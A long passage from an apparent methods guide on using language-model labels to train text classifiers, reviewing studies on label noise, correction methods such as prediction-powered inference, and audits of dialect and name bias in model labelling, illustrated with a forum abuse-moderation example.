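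Lu and Smith suggest that estimation errors grow where the labelling model's probabilities are far from the true ones, though they don't prove it. A simpler explanation may be that noise brings the scores of different categories closer together, so small random differences between training runs change more of the final answers. The manifesto dataset also had less training data, which would make this worse.

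The stability figures are somewhat uncertain because each comes from only five runs. One also looks odd, because accuracy with the 3-billion-parameter model's manifesto labels was apparently identical in every run even though half of the predictions changed. The larger pattern does not depend on that figure, since agreement fell with both models' labels on all four datasets.

### Media bias

The third study differed in using far more model-written labels than human ones. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025) aimed to detect news sentences with biased wording. Three open models, Zephyr 7B, OpenChat 3.5 and Llama 2 13B, labelled each sentence, and their majority vote set the label. The prompts included up to eight similar sentences that people had labelled, with explanations written by GPT-4. The researchers balanced the resulting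 dataset so that sources across the American political spectrum had equal shares of biased and neutral sentences.

They trained RoBERTa on 34,000 of these labels and compared it with RoBERTa trained on about 3,000 human labels from the existing BABE dataset. Their main measure was Matthews' correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. The forum's labels would score 0.60.

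On BABE's own test sentences, the classifier trained on human labels scored 0.678 and the one trained on model-written labels scored 0.662. The second classifier outscored the three-model vote that produced its labels (0.639) and each of the three models alone. This would be expected if some of the models' errors were scattered and training averaged them out.

The order was reversed on BASIL, a separate news dataset, where the classifier trained on model-written labels scored 0.205 and the one trained on BABE scored 0.174. Both scores are poor, partly because BASIL marks some sentences as biased for the information they include rather than their wording, and the researchers counted these as neutral. The comparison is still useful because the classifier trained on BABE had an advantage on BABE's own test set.

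To separate the effects of label quality and quantity, Horych and colleagues also trained a classifier on only 3,000 model-written labels. It scored 0.638 on BABE, 0.04 below the classifier trained on the same number of human labels. Using 34,000 labels closed more than half of that gap. The smaller set also produced lower precision and higher recall, as GPT-4's labels had on the social science tasks.

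#### Tests with altered sentences

Horych and colleagues then altered sentences in ways that should or should not change the answer. When they added loaded words such as "shockingly" and "outrageous" to neutral sentences, the classifier trained on model-written labels was correct in 66% of cases, against 41% for the one trained on human labels. It also recognised slightly more short factual sentences as neutral (96% against 95%).

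The classifier trained on human labels changed its predictions less often than the one trained on model-written labels when the researchers altered details that should not matter. Its predictions stayed the same in 98.4% of cases when they swapped locations and in 97.1% when they replaced names with pronouns, compared with 97.1% and 95.7% for the other classifier. The largest of these gaps, 89.5% against 85.2%, came from replacing one minority group with another.

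These results suggest that the classifier trained on model-written labels relied more on individual words. That helps when a word makes a sentence biased, but it can cause errors when the word only names a place or a group. The researchers trained each classifier only once, so differences of one or two points could easily come from chance. The results for loaded words and minority groups are more convincing because the gaps are larger, but those results also need repeating.

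### Why the studies seem to disagree

Pangakis and Wolken recommend training classifiers on language models' labels, while Lu and Smith warn against it for anything important. Their results conflict less than their conclusions do. Both used the same collection of manifesto sentences, sorted into past, present and future. In Pangakis and Wolken's experiment, BERT's average F1 over the three categories was 0.78 with human labels and 0.75 with GPT-4's. In Lu and Smith's, RoBERTa's fell from 0.79 to 0.61 with labels from the larger Qwen model. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the classifier and the use of separate yes-or-no questions for the three categories, but most of the gap is probably due to GPT-4 being a much stronger model than Qwen.

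How difficult the task is for the labelling model also matters. RoBERTa reached 96% at sorting products when it was trained on good labels, but the 3-billion-parameter model did poorly at the same task, and RoBERTa learned that model's mistakes. A team therefore cannot assume that a language model will label a task well just because classifiers usually do well on it.

The losses were small on film reviews and media bias, which are both yes-or-no tasks. With more categories, a labelling model has more ways to be wrong, and some of the categories are usually rare. Rare categories remain a problem even when a scheme is split into yes-or-no questions. Pangakis and Wolken split their schemes this way throughout, and their three worst losses were on categories with relatively few examples. Their median gives these tasks no more weight than tasks with small losses, so it understates the loss for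 a researcher who needs one of those categories.

The two papers also seem to disagree about noise because Pangakis and Wolken removed only the unstable labels, while Lu and Smith measured the damage from all the errors together. Unstable errors can do little harm to a classifier while stable ones do a lot, so both findings can be right.

### Results with newer labelling models

Studies from 2026 suggest that the gap has closed on some yes-or-no tasks, at least when the human labels are noisy too. It remains when the human labels have been carefully checked, and on a task with dozens of categories.

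Language models' labels have improved. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers labelled the same texts without discussing them. Recent models agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on the texts that the researchers also disagreed on. Some of what earlier studies counted as model error therefore probably came from ambiguity in the text or the category scheme.

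The study did not train any classifiers, so it does not settle the matter for training. Two labellers can also agree equally often with a third while making different mistakes, and a classifier would learn the systematic ones. GPT-5.5 helped write the category schemes, which may have made them easier for language models to follow, though the researchers found similar results with the more detailed original schemes from three papers.

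Newer models also vary in quality. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a study of social media posts, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.846 without any examples in its prompt, while a trained BERT classifier scored 0.824 and GPT-5.6-luna scored 0.806. A team that chose GPT-5.6-luna would start with labels worse than the BERT classifier's predictions.

#### Hostile comments on TikTok

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) come closest to repeating the earlier comparisons using recent labelling models. They trained four types of classifier to find hostility towards immigrants in German comments on political TikTok accounts, using labels from crowdworkers, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5-122B. They trained each type from ten random starting points and tested the classifiers on comments that at least three people had labelled.

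With the same 3,800 training comments, GPT-5.2's labels worked about as well as the human ones. With nearly 25,000 comments, they worked considerably better and cost $28, compared with $316 for the 3,800 human labels. At this larger scale, Qwen3.5's labels at least matched the human ones.

This is good evidence that a recent model can replace inexpensive crowdworkers, but weaker evidence that it can replace careful annotators. Each of the 3,800 training comments had a label from only one crowdworker, and where several people labelled the same comment, their agreement was moderate (alpha between 0.43 and 0.49). The human training labels must therefore also have contained many mistakes.

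The result also depended on the prompt. The researchers asked whether a comment mentioned immigrants or immigration, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively, instead of asking only whether it was hostile to immigrants. With these two questions, GPT-5.2 flagged 21.8% of the comments. With a single question, it flagged 30.2%, and the advantage over human labels disappeared. Only the two-question version of GPT-5.2 had a balance of false flags and misses similar to that of human labels. The other versions flagged too many comments about border control and competition for jobs or money. These errors depend on the text, so more data does not correct them.

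#### Cybersecurity tweets

The human labels were much better in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026). Two annotators with cybersecurity expertise labelled every tweet as relevant or irrelevant to a specific threat, and the researchers kept only the tweets on which the two annotators agreed. Llama-3.3-70B supplied the machine labels.

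Four classifiers had F1 scores 2.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher when trained on 1,497 human labels than when trained on the same number of Llama labels. Increasing the number of Llama labels to 11,451 reduced the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. Most of the remaining gap was in precision. One classifier's precision fell from 97% to 91%, while its recall rose slightly.

For many purposes, a loss of two points is acceptable when the labels cost less than 70 cents. But removing the tweets on which the experts disagreed made the test unusually clear-cut, and both kinds of classifier would probably do worse on the full stream of tweets. Llama-3.3-70B was also weaker than GPT-5.2, so the study does not show that the best current models would produce the same gap.

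#### Software flaws in 57 categories

A team can use model-written labels to replace human ones or to add to a small human-labelled set. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tried the second approach in *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*. Their classifier reads a description of a software flaw and suggests which of 57 types of attack could exploit it; several may apply at once. They had expert labels for 1,207 flaws, and Qwen3.5-122B labelled another 984.

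The language model's labels matched the experts' poorly, with an F1 of 0.39, slightly below the classifier's own 0.41. Adding all 984 labels to the training set did not improve the classifier's top five suggestions. The share of correct attacks among them went from 67.3% to 65.1%, which is within the variation between runs. Macro-F1 fell more clearly, from 0.177 to 0.151, because the extra labels made the classifier worse on the rarer categories.

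Increasing the number of expert-labelled training examples from 243 to 972 did improve the classifier, raising the share of correct attacks in the top five from 55.6% to 67.3% and macro-F1 from 0.114 to 0.177. The classifier could therefore still learn from more examples, but only from better-labelled ones. This is a harder test than most, since the experts themselves often disagree about which attacks apply, but it shows that even a recent and fairly large model may label a long category scheme badly.

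#### Unstable results

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy got two different wrong answers before reaching that conclusion. They first trained once with expert labels and once with 297 model-written labels added, and the added labels appeared to lower the share of correct attacks in the top five by 5 percentage points. When they repeated both conditions five times, the added labels appeared to raise it by 3 points. When they repeated the experiment again, they found no gain.

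The cause was how they chose the final version of each classifier. They saved a version after each of 40 passes through the training data and kept the one that scored highest on the 119 test examples. With so few examples, a version could score highest by luck, and tiny differences in computation were enough to change which version they kept. Three runs with identical settings scored 63.6%, 68.3% and 68.5%. They fixed the problem by choosing the version on separate validation examples and using the test examples only once.

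Other small models trained on a larger model's outputs can vary even more. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) tested models with fewer than a billion parameters and found that their accuracy at labelling the tone of a text ranged from 11.8% to 58.1% between training runs. All the runs agreed on the tone of only 12 of 93 texts.

The forum should therefore train its classifier at least five times on each set of labels before deciding which set is better. It should compare the individual predictions as well as the average scores, because two runs with the same F1 may flag different people's posts. Training BERT on a few thousand posts is quick, so repeating it takes far less time than collecting more human labels.

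## Repairing the labels or correcting the results

A team whose labels contain too many mistakes can either improve the classifier or correct the statistics it calculates from the classifier's output. To improve the classifier, it can have people replace some of the labels or use a training method that is less affected by wrong ones. The forum needs a better classifier if it removes individual posts. A researcher who only wants to know how much of the forum is abusive can correct the total instead, which is often easier.

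### Replacing the least certain labels

If a labelling model is usually unsure when it is wrong, people can find many of its mistakes by checking the labels it was least sure about. Entropy is a common measure of this uncertainty:

H(x) = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability the labelling model gives to category y for text x, and the sum covers all the categories. With two categories and natural logarithms, entropy is 0.69 when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, 0.33 when they are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.06 when they are 0.99 and 0.01.

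Lu and Smith ranked their training texts by entropy and replaced Qwen2.5-7B's labels with human ones on the 5% or 25% with the highest entropy. In a training set of 5,000 texts, that is 250 or 1,250 human labels. They ranked the texts instead of setting a fixed cut-off because language models' probabilities are often too high or too low.

The human labels helped little. Accuracy was 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points lower on three of the four datasets than with Qwen's unaltered labels, though chance could explain differences of that size. Macro-F1 rose by two points on manifestos and five on tweets, so the human labels helped somewhat with the rarer categories.

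Entropy doesn't reveal mistakes that the model makes confidently, and these can be common. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, 2026) used Llama-3-8B to label three hate-speech datasets and kept only the labels to which the model gave a probability of at least 85%. In the three datasets, 7%, 24% and 35% of the kept labels were wrong. Nearly all the mistakes in the third dataset were non-hateful texts labelled as hateful.

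### Labelling each text several times

Lu and Smith also had Qwen label the texts several times with different worked examples in the prompt, and used a human label wherever the answer changed. The table compares this "ensemble" with the entropy method. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha among five training runs.

| | Qwen's labels | Uncertain labels replaced | Inconsistent labels replaced | Human labels |
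|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products, macro-F1 | 92.9% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| Products, agreement | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Manifestos, macro-F1 | 60.6% | 62.5% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| Manifestos, agreement | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Tweets, macro-F1 | 56.5% | 61.4% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Tweets, agreement | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

Lu and Smith write in their introduction that the two methods recover only 60–75% of the gap between model-written and human labels, and that neither makes training more stable. But the ensemble did better than that in their own results, closing 68% of the macro-F1 gap on products, 92% on manifestos and 94% on tweets. It also brought agreement between classifiers close to the level for human labels on products and manifestos, though it did not make them more consistent on tweets.

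The ensemble may have done better because people replaced more labels. If Qwen changed its answer on a third of the manifesto sentences, for example, a third of the training labels came from people. A team should count the inconsistent texts in a small batch before committing to this method.

Lu and Smith worry that labelling everything several times cancels the savings from using a model. That matters less now that models are cheap. At the price Hakimi and colleagues paid for GPT-5.2, labelling 25,000 short comments five times would cost about $140, which is usually less than the human labels would cost.

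### Training the classifier to resist wrong labels

Other methods need no human labels but take more computing and programming. Many of them work because neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label that differs from the classifier's prediction early in training is probably wrong.

This works poorly with classifiers such as BERT, which have already learned a lot about language. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Noise-Robust Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Language Models via External Guidance*, trained BERT on two news and discussion datasets in which 20% of the labels were wrong. BERT soon became about as confident on the mislabelled texts as on the others. They therefore compared labels with a large language model's answers and treated a label as almost certainly correct if the two matched. That makes sense when people or keyword rules wrote the labels,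 but a language model will mostly agree with labels it wrote itself.

#### How SiDyP works

Ye and colleagues developed SiDyP, a method that looks for evidence in similar texts instead. It first trains BERT on the noisy labels and records how BERT's numerical representation of each text changes during training. Mislabelled texts tend to lie farther from their assigned category, and that distance tends to vary more. If the team estimates that 20% of the labels are wrong, SiDyP treats the 20% of texts that show these signs most strongly as suspect. The forum could take this estimate from its human-labelled sample.

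SiDyP then finds each text's nearest neighbours among the texts it does not suspect, and counts their labels. Suppose six of a text's ten neighbours are labelled computer hardware, three electronics and one cars. These three labels become candidates with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If one weight is above a threshold, SiDyP keeps only that label. If none is, but the top two weights add up to more than a second threshold, it keeps those two labels. Otherwise it keeps all the candidates.

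The last stage trains a diffusion model to turn random noise into a correct label step by step, given the text and its noisy label. Training starts with the texts that have one accepted label. The model then predicts labels for the rest, and when a prediction matches one of a text's candidate labels, that candidate's weight increases. Training continues on labels drawn at random according to these weights, so the likelier candidates are gradually used more often.

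To classify a text, SiDyP combines the two models:

p(y | x) = Σ p(ỹ | x) p(y | ỹ, x)

BERT estimates the first factor, the probability that the labelling model would give text x the label ỹ. The diffusion model estimates the second, the probability that the correct category is y given that label and the text. The sum is over all possible noisy labels.

#### What SiDyP achieved

Ye and colleagues tested SiDyP with labels from five language models, including Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. It raised BERT's accuracy by an average of 7.2 percentage points when the labelling prompt had no worked examples and 7.3 points when it included some.

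These averages depend heavily on SemEval, the dataset of word relationships on which about half of Llama-3-70B's labels were wrong. SemEval supplied five of the eight results without examples, and no labelling model got more than 58% of the dataset's labels right. With Llama-3-70B's labels, SiDyP raised accuracy on SemEval from 51.6% to 64.3%. The average gain on the other three datasets was about 3 points. SiDyP reached 72.7% when sorting newsgroup posts by topic, below Llama's own 74.0%.

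The table shows accuracy on SemEval after training on Llama's labels or on artificially corrupted ones, with about half of the labels wrong in each case. JoCoR, an older method, trains two classifiers together, mainly on texts for which both have low loss.

| Source of the wrong labels | BERT | JoCoR | SiDyP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial: uniform | 65.1% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| Artificial: dependent on the text | 59.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% |
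| Artificial: always the same wrong category | 41.0% | 44.9% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 51.6% | 53.3% | 64.3% |

Llama's errors did much more damage than the same proportion of uniform errors. They were also harder to repair, since JoCoR gained more than 8 points under uniform noise but less than 2 with Llama's labels. A method that performs well on artificial noise may therefore help little with labels written by a language model.

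SiDyP has a similar weakness, because it assumes that most of a text's neighbours have the right label. On the forum, a harmless post that quotes abuse would mostly have other such posts as neighbours. The labelling model marked 80% of these posts as abusive, so SiDyP would probably confirm the mistake. It also helps less when the labels are good. On financial claims, where Llama was 95.5% accurate with examples in the prompt, SiDyP raised BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 96.0%. Most teams would probably gain more from a stronger labelling model or a clearer category scheme.

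### Buying human labels selectively

Shubeli and colleagues studied how many human labels a team should buy and which texts people should label. They trained BERT on one of their three hate-speech datasets and adapted it to another, repeating this for all six ordered pairs. A forum that adopts a classifier built for a different website faces a similar problem.

They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the average AUC over the six pairings when they randomly chose which texts humans would label.

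| Human labels bought | Without Llama's labels | With Llama's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.672 | 0.861 |
| 200 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| 1,000 | 0.852 | 0.882 |
| 2,000 | 0.891 | 0.899 |

Llama's labels helped most when human labels were scarce. They raised the AUC by 0.100 with 200 human labels, but by only 0.008 with 2,000. Labels from OLMo-1B, a much weaker model, no longer helped with 2,000 human labels.

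Using the combined labels also had to beat classifying the texts directly with Llama, which averaged 0.874. Depending on the pairing, 200 to 800 human labels were enough for BERT to beat the best option without human labels, if the researchers used the most successful method of choosing texts. With random selection, BERT needed up to 1,600. At the $187 per thousand that Pangakis and Wolken estimated for research assistants, 800 labels would cost about $150.

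The method of choosing texts for human labelling generally made little difference. The researchers tried picking texts on which BERT was uncertain, Llama was uncertain, or the two disagreed. Llama had mislabelled 40% of the texts chosen by disagreement, compared with 26% of those chosen at random. Yet with 200 human labels, the average AUC differed by less than 0.01 between all the methods. Llama's uncertainty did help on one dataset, where 800 labels on texts chosen this way worked as well as 1,200 or 1,600 on texts chosen at random.

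The human labels should come from the kind of text the classifier will be used on. On one dataset's official test set, BERT scored 0.66 and 0.68 after 2,000 human labels, compared with Llama's 0.76. Those labels came from the dataset's training tweets, where certain hashtags and terms appeared with hate speech more or less often than in the test tweets. A forum should therefore label its own recent posts and add new ones as its members' language changes.

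### Correcting the total

Researchers often want a percentage or a comparison rather than a decision about each text. In the 10,000-post example, the labelling model flagged 1,520 posts as abusive, so the raw count gives a rate of 15.2%, when the true rate is 10%.

If people label a random sample of 250 posts, they will find 18 false flags and 5 misses on average. With abusive counted as 1 and harmless as 0, the average human label is 13/250, or 5.2 percentage points, lower than the average model label. Subtracting these 5.2 points from 15.2% gives 10%. The same method works on a trained classifier's output, as long as the sample was not used in training it.

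This corrects the total but doesn't change any individual label. The forum learns that it has about 520 more flags than abusive posts, but not which flags are wrong, so it cannot use the correction to decide whose posts to remove.

#### Prediction-powered inference

The calculation above is a simple case of prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general version:

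estimate = λ × (average model label on the other texts) + average of (human label − λ × model label) on the sample

The number λ controls how much the estimate relies on the model. At λ = 1 the estimate is essentially the calculation above, and at λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average, however biased the model is. With λ = 0.5, for example, the forum would add half of 15.2% to an average difference of 2.4 points, which again gives 10%.

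The choice of λ affects the margin of error, which is about 3.7 percentage points with 250 human labels alone. Setting λ = 1 doesn't reduce it, because the model makes so many mistakes that correcting them adds as much uncertainty as its labels remove. The best value here is about 0.5, which reduces the margin to 3.0 points.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses such gains as an "effective sample size", the number of human labels that would give the same margin without a model. The forum's effective sample size is about 390, so the model's 10,000 labels narrow the margin only as much as about 140 extra human labels would. A more accurate model would save more. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating in advance how many human labels a study needs.

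#### Design-based supervised learning

A similar method corrects regressions and other comparisons, such as those testing whether new members post more abuse than established ones. These analyses can give wrong results even when the labels are accurate overall, as Yang and Wang's drug study showed. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

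Their solution, design-based supervised learning, uses the formula that Chew and Williams later adapted for unreliable annotators. Each text gets the value

Ỹ = g + (R/π)(Y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the human label, Y is the human label, R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the text is selected for human labelling.

A statistical model learns to make the prediction g from the language model's label and whatever else is known about the text. It never uses a text's own human label in the prediction for that text. If the forum used only the flag, g would be about 0.53 for flagged posts and 0.02 for the rest. The difference is about 0.5, the same as the best λ, so the two methods agree in this simple case.

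With 250 posts selected from 10,000, π is 1/40. A flagged post that nobody checked keeps its value of 0.53, and a flagged post that a person judged harmless gets −20.7. These values are right only on average, but the researcher can use them as the outcome in a regression.

Neither method requires assumptions about the language model's mistakes, but both treat the human labels as correct and require every text to have a known, nonzero chance of selection.

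#### A test with recent models

*Beyond Hard Labels* compares these corrections using labels from GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B. One test used 4,271 reports of protests, 450 of them with human labels, to estimate how the types of protest varied by year and region. The typical error was 5.2 percentage points with human labels alone and 4.3 to 4.4 with design-based supervised learning. The simplest correction, with λ fixed at 1, was no better than human labels alone, with an error of 5.2 to 5.4 points.

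Keeping each model's probabilities, instead of only its top category, lowered the error of design-based supervised learning to between 4.1 and 4.3 points. The improvement was small but appeared in all nine combinations of model and dataset. It takes almost no extra effort, so it is worth asking for the probabilities and saving them.

The uncorrected labels did better still on the protest reports, with errors of 3.4 to 4.0 points. A correction removes bias but adds random error from the small human sample, which can increase the total error when the bias is small. On a set of news sentences, however, Qwen's uncorrected probabilities were off by 16.8 points, compared with 12.4 for human labels alone. Without a human sample, a researcher cannot tell whether the bias is small or large.

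#### Three models instead of human labels

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, propose a correction that needs no human labels. If a model's recall r and false positive rate f are known, each label can be converted to

M = (X − f)/(r − f)

where X is 1 for a flagged post and 0 otherwise. With the forum's rates of 80% and 8%, a flagged post counts as 1.28 and an unflagged one as −0.11. The average over all 10,000 posts is 0.10, as it should be.

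Egami and Shin estimate r and f from how at least three models agree and disagree. This requires the models' mistakes to be independent after accounting for the correct label and measurable features of the text, such as its length or subject. Egami and Shin offer statistical checks of this assumption and suggest using models from different families.

This is a strong assumption, because language models often make the same mistakes. If all three models misapply the category scheme and flag posts that only quote abuse, their agreement will look like evidence that the posts are abusive. A few hundred human labels are a safer basis for the correction when a team can afford them.

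### How often the model changes a study's conclusion

Errors in the labels matter most when a conclusion depends on a small difference between groups. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from the social sciences with 18 models, the strongest from the GPT-4o generation. They used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels.

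The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about half the time. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels showed none in 32% of cases and the opposite difference in 4%.

Some of these conclusions were wrong only in a technical sense, because the study counts a conclusion as wrong if one set of labels gives a statistically significant result and the other does not, even if the two estimates are nearly the same. Error rates came close to 70% for results near the threshold of significance. But they remained substantial for clearer results, so borderline cases do not explain all the errors.

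Researchers could change many of the results through their choice of model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination produced a significant result. For 98% of the real differences, at least one combination hid the difference, and for 68%, at least one reversed it. With about 90 combinations per task, some false results would appear by chance. But even using only the seven best models, a researcher could produce a false difference in 70% of cases and hide a real one in 68%.

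This can happen even when the labels score well on the human sample. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 96% led to the wrong conclusion 16% of the time. Researchers should therefore choose the model and prompt before they see the results, and report every combination they tried.

#### Do the corrections help?

Baumann and colleagues also tested ways of using 25 to 1,000 human labels. When they replaced the model's labels with human ones where available, 30–38% of the comparisons with no real difference still came out as significant. Design-based supervised learning reduced this rate considerably. A related method, confidence-driven inference, brought it down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels.

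However, the corrected analyses missed real differences much more often, by up to 60 percentage points. This is mostly because the uncorrected analyses treated thousands of model-written labels as correct, which made their margins of error far too narrow. A corrected analysis that depends on 100 human labels has a wide margin of error and cannot detect a small difference.

With 1,000 human labels and no model, about 20% of conclusions were wrong, fewer on average than with any method that used a model's labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* found the opposite for design-based supervised learning, which beat human labels alone in every comparison when it kept the models' probabilities. The newer models and the probabilities may explain part of the difference. Baumann and colleagues also included datasets in which people had labelled up to 70% of the texts, so a model could add little.

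In principle, a well-tuned correction should give an estimate at least as precise as one from the human labels alone, but the tuning is unreliable when the sample is small. A researcher with a few hundred human labels can calculate the margin of error with and without the correction, before looking at the estimates, and use the method with the narrower margin.

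## Testing the labels for bias against groups

Labels that are accurate overall can still treat one group of people much worse than another. In the forum example, the labelling model flagged 80% of the abusive posts and 8% of the harmless ones. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 posts are in African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules, and that abuse is as common in these posts as in the rest. The overall figures could then hide this difference:

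| | African American English | Other posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Abusive posts | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 6% | 8% |
| Share of posts flagged | 31.4% | 13.4% | 15.2% |

The labels are still 90.8% accurate, but three quarters of the flagged posts in African American English are harmless, compared with 40% of the other flagged posts. A researcher who used these labels would conclude that speakers of the dialect post abuse more than twice as often as other members, and a classifier trained on them could learn the same error.

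### Comparing error rates between groups

The most direct test is to have people label a sample of texts for each group, then calculate the language model's false positive rate and false negative rate (the share of abusive posts it misses) for that group. The groups can be the people who write the texts or the people the texts discuss.

Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, compared labeling errors across the groups that texts discuss. They used statements from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written hateful and harmless statements, with about 200 on each of six groups. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash missed 33% of the hateful statements about Black people but 62% of those about Mexicans. It wrongly flagged 17% of the harmless statements about Jewish people but only 3% of those about Mexicans.

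The test needs many texts, because the false positive rate depends only on harmless posts and the false negative rate only on abusive ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about this many texts from each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

About 50 harmless posts from each group are enough to detect the forum's gap between 26% and 6%. Detecting a gap between 11% and 6% takes about 480 from each. If the model missed 30% of the abuse in one group and 20% in the other, the forum would need about 290 abusive posts from each group to detect the difference, but the whole collection has only 100 in African American English. A random sample of 250 posts would include about 22 harmless posts in the dialect, so the forum should sample each group separately.

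This test treats the human labels as correct. If the annotators also mistake the dialect for abuse, the model will look fair. A gap can also arise without bias, since two groups may write about different subjects, some of them harder to label.

### Changing only the name or the dialect

A matched-pair test shows whether a name or dialect itself changes the model's label. The team writes two versions of each text that differ only in that feature, has the model label both, and counts how often the label changes in each direction. The test needs no human labels, because both versions should get the same label, whatever that label is.

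Suppose the forum tests 500 pairs, and the model flags only the African American English version in 40 and only the standard English version in 10. The labels differ in 10% of pairs, and the gap is (40 − 10)/500, or 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. The gap is the better measure of bias because any small rewording can change the label on a borderline post, in either direction. The team should also label some identical copies twice to see how often labels change when the text does not.

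About 150 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between groups if the label changes in 20% of pairs. For the same chance of detecting a one-point gap, with the label changing in 5% of pairs, the test needs about 3,900. Writing that many pairs is expensive, although labelling them is cheap.

Swapping names also works only when the rest of the text fits the new name. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) excludes sentences with details that could identify the original politician, such as a specific event or a unique job. Swapping the name in such a sentence could make it false, and the model's output might change because of the false statement instead of the name.

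Matched pairs cannot reveal a mistake unrelated to the altered words. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), three open models labelled the stance of tweets about abortion. People had marked 67.5% of the tweets as opposed to abortion, but Mistral and Qwen each marked 43.9% as opposed and Zephyr 27.9%, because they labelled many opponents' tweets as taking no side. Changing the names in those tweets would not expose the problem, but comparing error rates for opponents and supporters would.

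### Names and dialect in 19 models

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) ran both kinds of matched-pair test on 19 models from nine organisations. The models made more than four million judgements between January and March 2026. They included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all weaker than the best models of late 2026.

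For the dialect test, Törnberg wrote 15 short introductions and 20 confrontational or frustrated messages, each in both standard and African American English. The models answered 16 yes-or-no questions about them. For the name test, the models answered 39 questions about 211 short self-introductions, with first names typical of Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic or White people. The table shows the average change in the share of "yes" answers across the 19 models, in percentage points.

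| Question | African American English instead of standard English | Black name instead of White name |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | −0.9 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | −2.0 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | +3.1 |
| Self-disciplined | −14.8 | −6.0 |
| Toxic | +9.1 | not tested |

#### Dialect

All 19 models rated the dialect versions as less professional, less educated, less hireable and angrier, and 18 rated them as more toxic. In an extreme case, Llama 4 Maverick associated the writer with imprisonment in 22% of its answers about the dialect introductions and none about the standard ones.

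Whether the largest gap is an error depends on how the category is defined. Törnberg argues that African American English follows its own rules, so there is no linguistic reason to call it unprofessional. But many readers use "professional tone" to mean standard English, and a category scheme could define it that way, though the labels would then partly measure dialect. A similar definition would not justify gaps in hireability or toxicity, because the two versions had the same content.

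The small number of texts is a more serious limitation. Törnberg ran each question 50 times per model, which makes the average for each text more reliable but doesn't show how the models would label other texts. A gap of 77 points across 15 pairs is too large to come from one or two odd examples. The toxicity gap is less certain because it comes from 20 confrontational messages, and it could be smaller or larger for ordinary posts. Törnberg also created the dialect versions by applying nine grammatical features, so they may not read like natural writing.

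#### Names

The name effects were much smaller. Of 2,964 combinations of model, question and minority group, only 116, or 3.9%, remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The evidence for a wider pattern is mostly that different models' ratings shifted in the same direction. For example, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, by an average of 1.2 points, but only one model's gap was significant. Asian names raised ratings of intelligence by 4.3 points and lowered ratings of confidence by 3.6.

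Such agreement would be very unlikely if each model's direction were random. But every model was given the same names, so any quirk in the lists would affect all of them. For instance, the "Arab" list includes Rajesh, Alain and Arlene. The introductions also contained little relevant information. One reads, after the name, "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." A name may matter less in a text that has more relevant information.

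#### The reversal on hireability

All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 3.1 points for Black names and 7.6 for Arab names. The same models rated speakers of African American English as much less hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers trained their models to avoid the best-known form of hiring discrimination and overcorrected, but did little about dialect bias. The experiment did not test that explanation, but it shows that an audit using only names could find a bias in favour of minority applicants and miss a much larger one against them.

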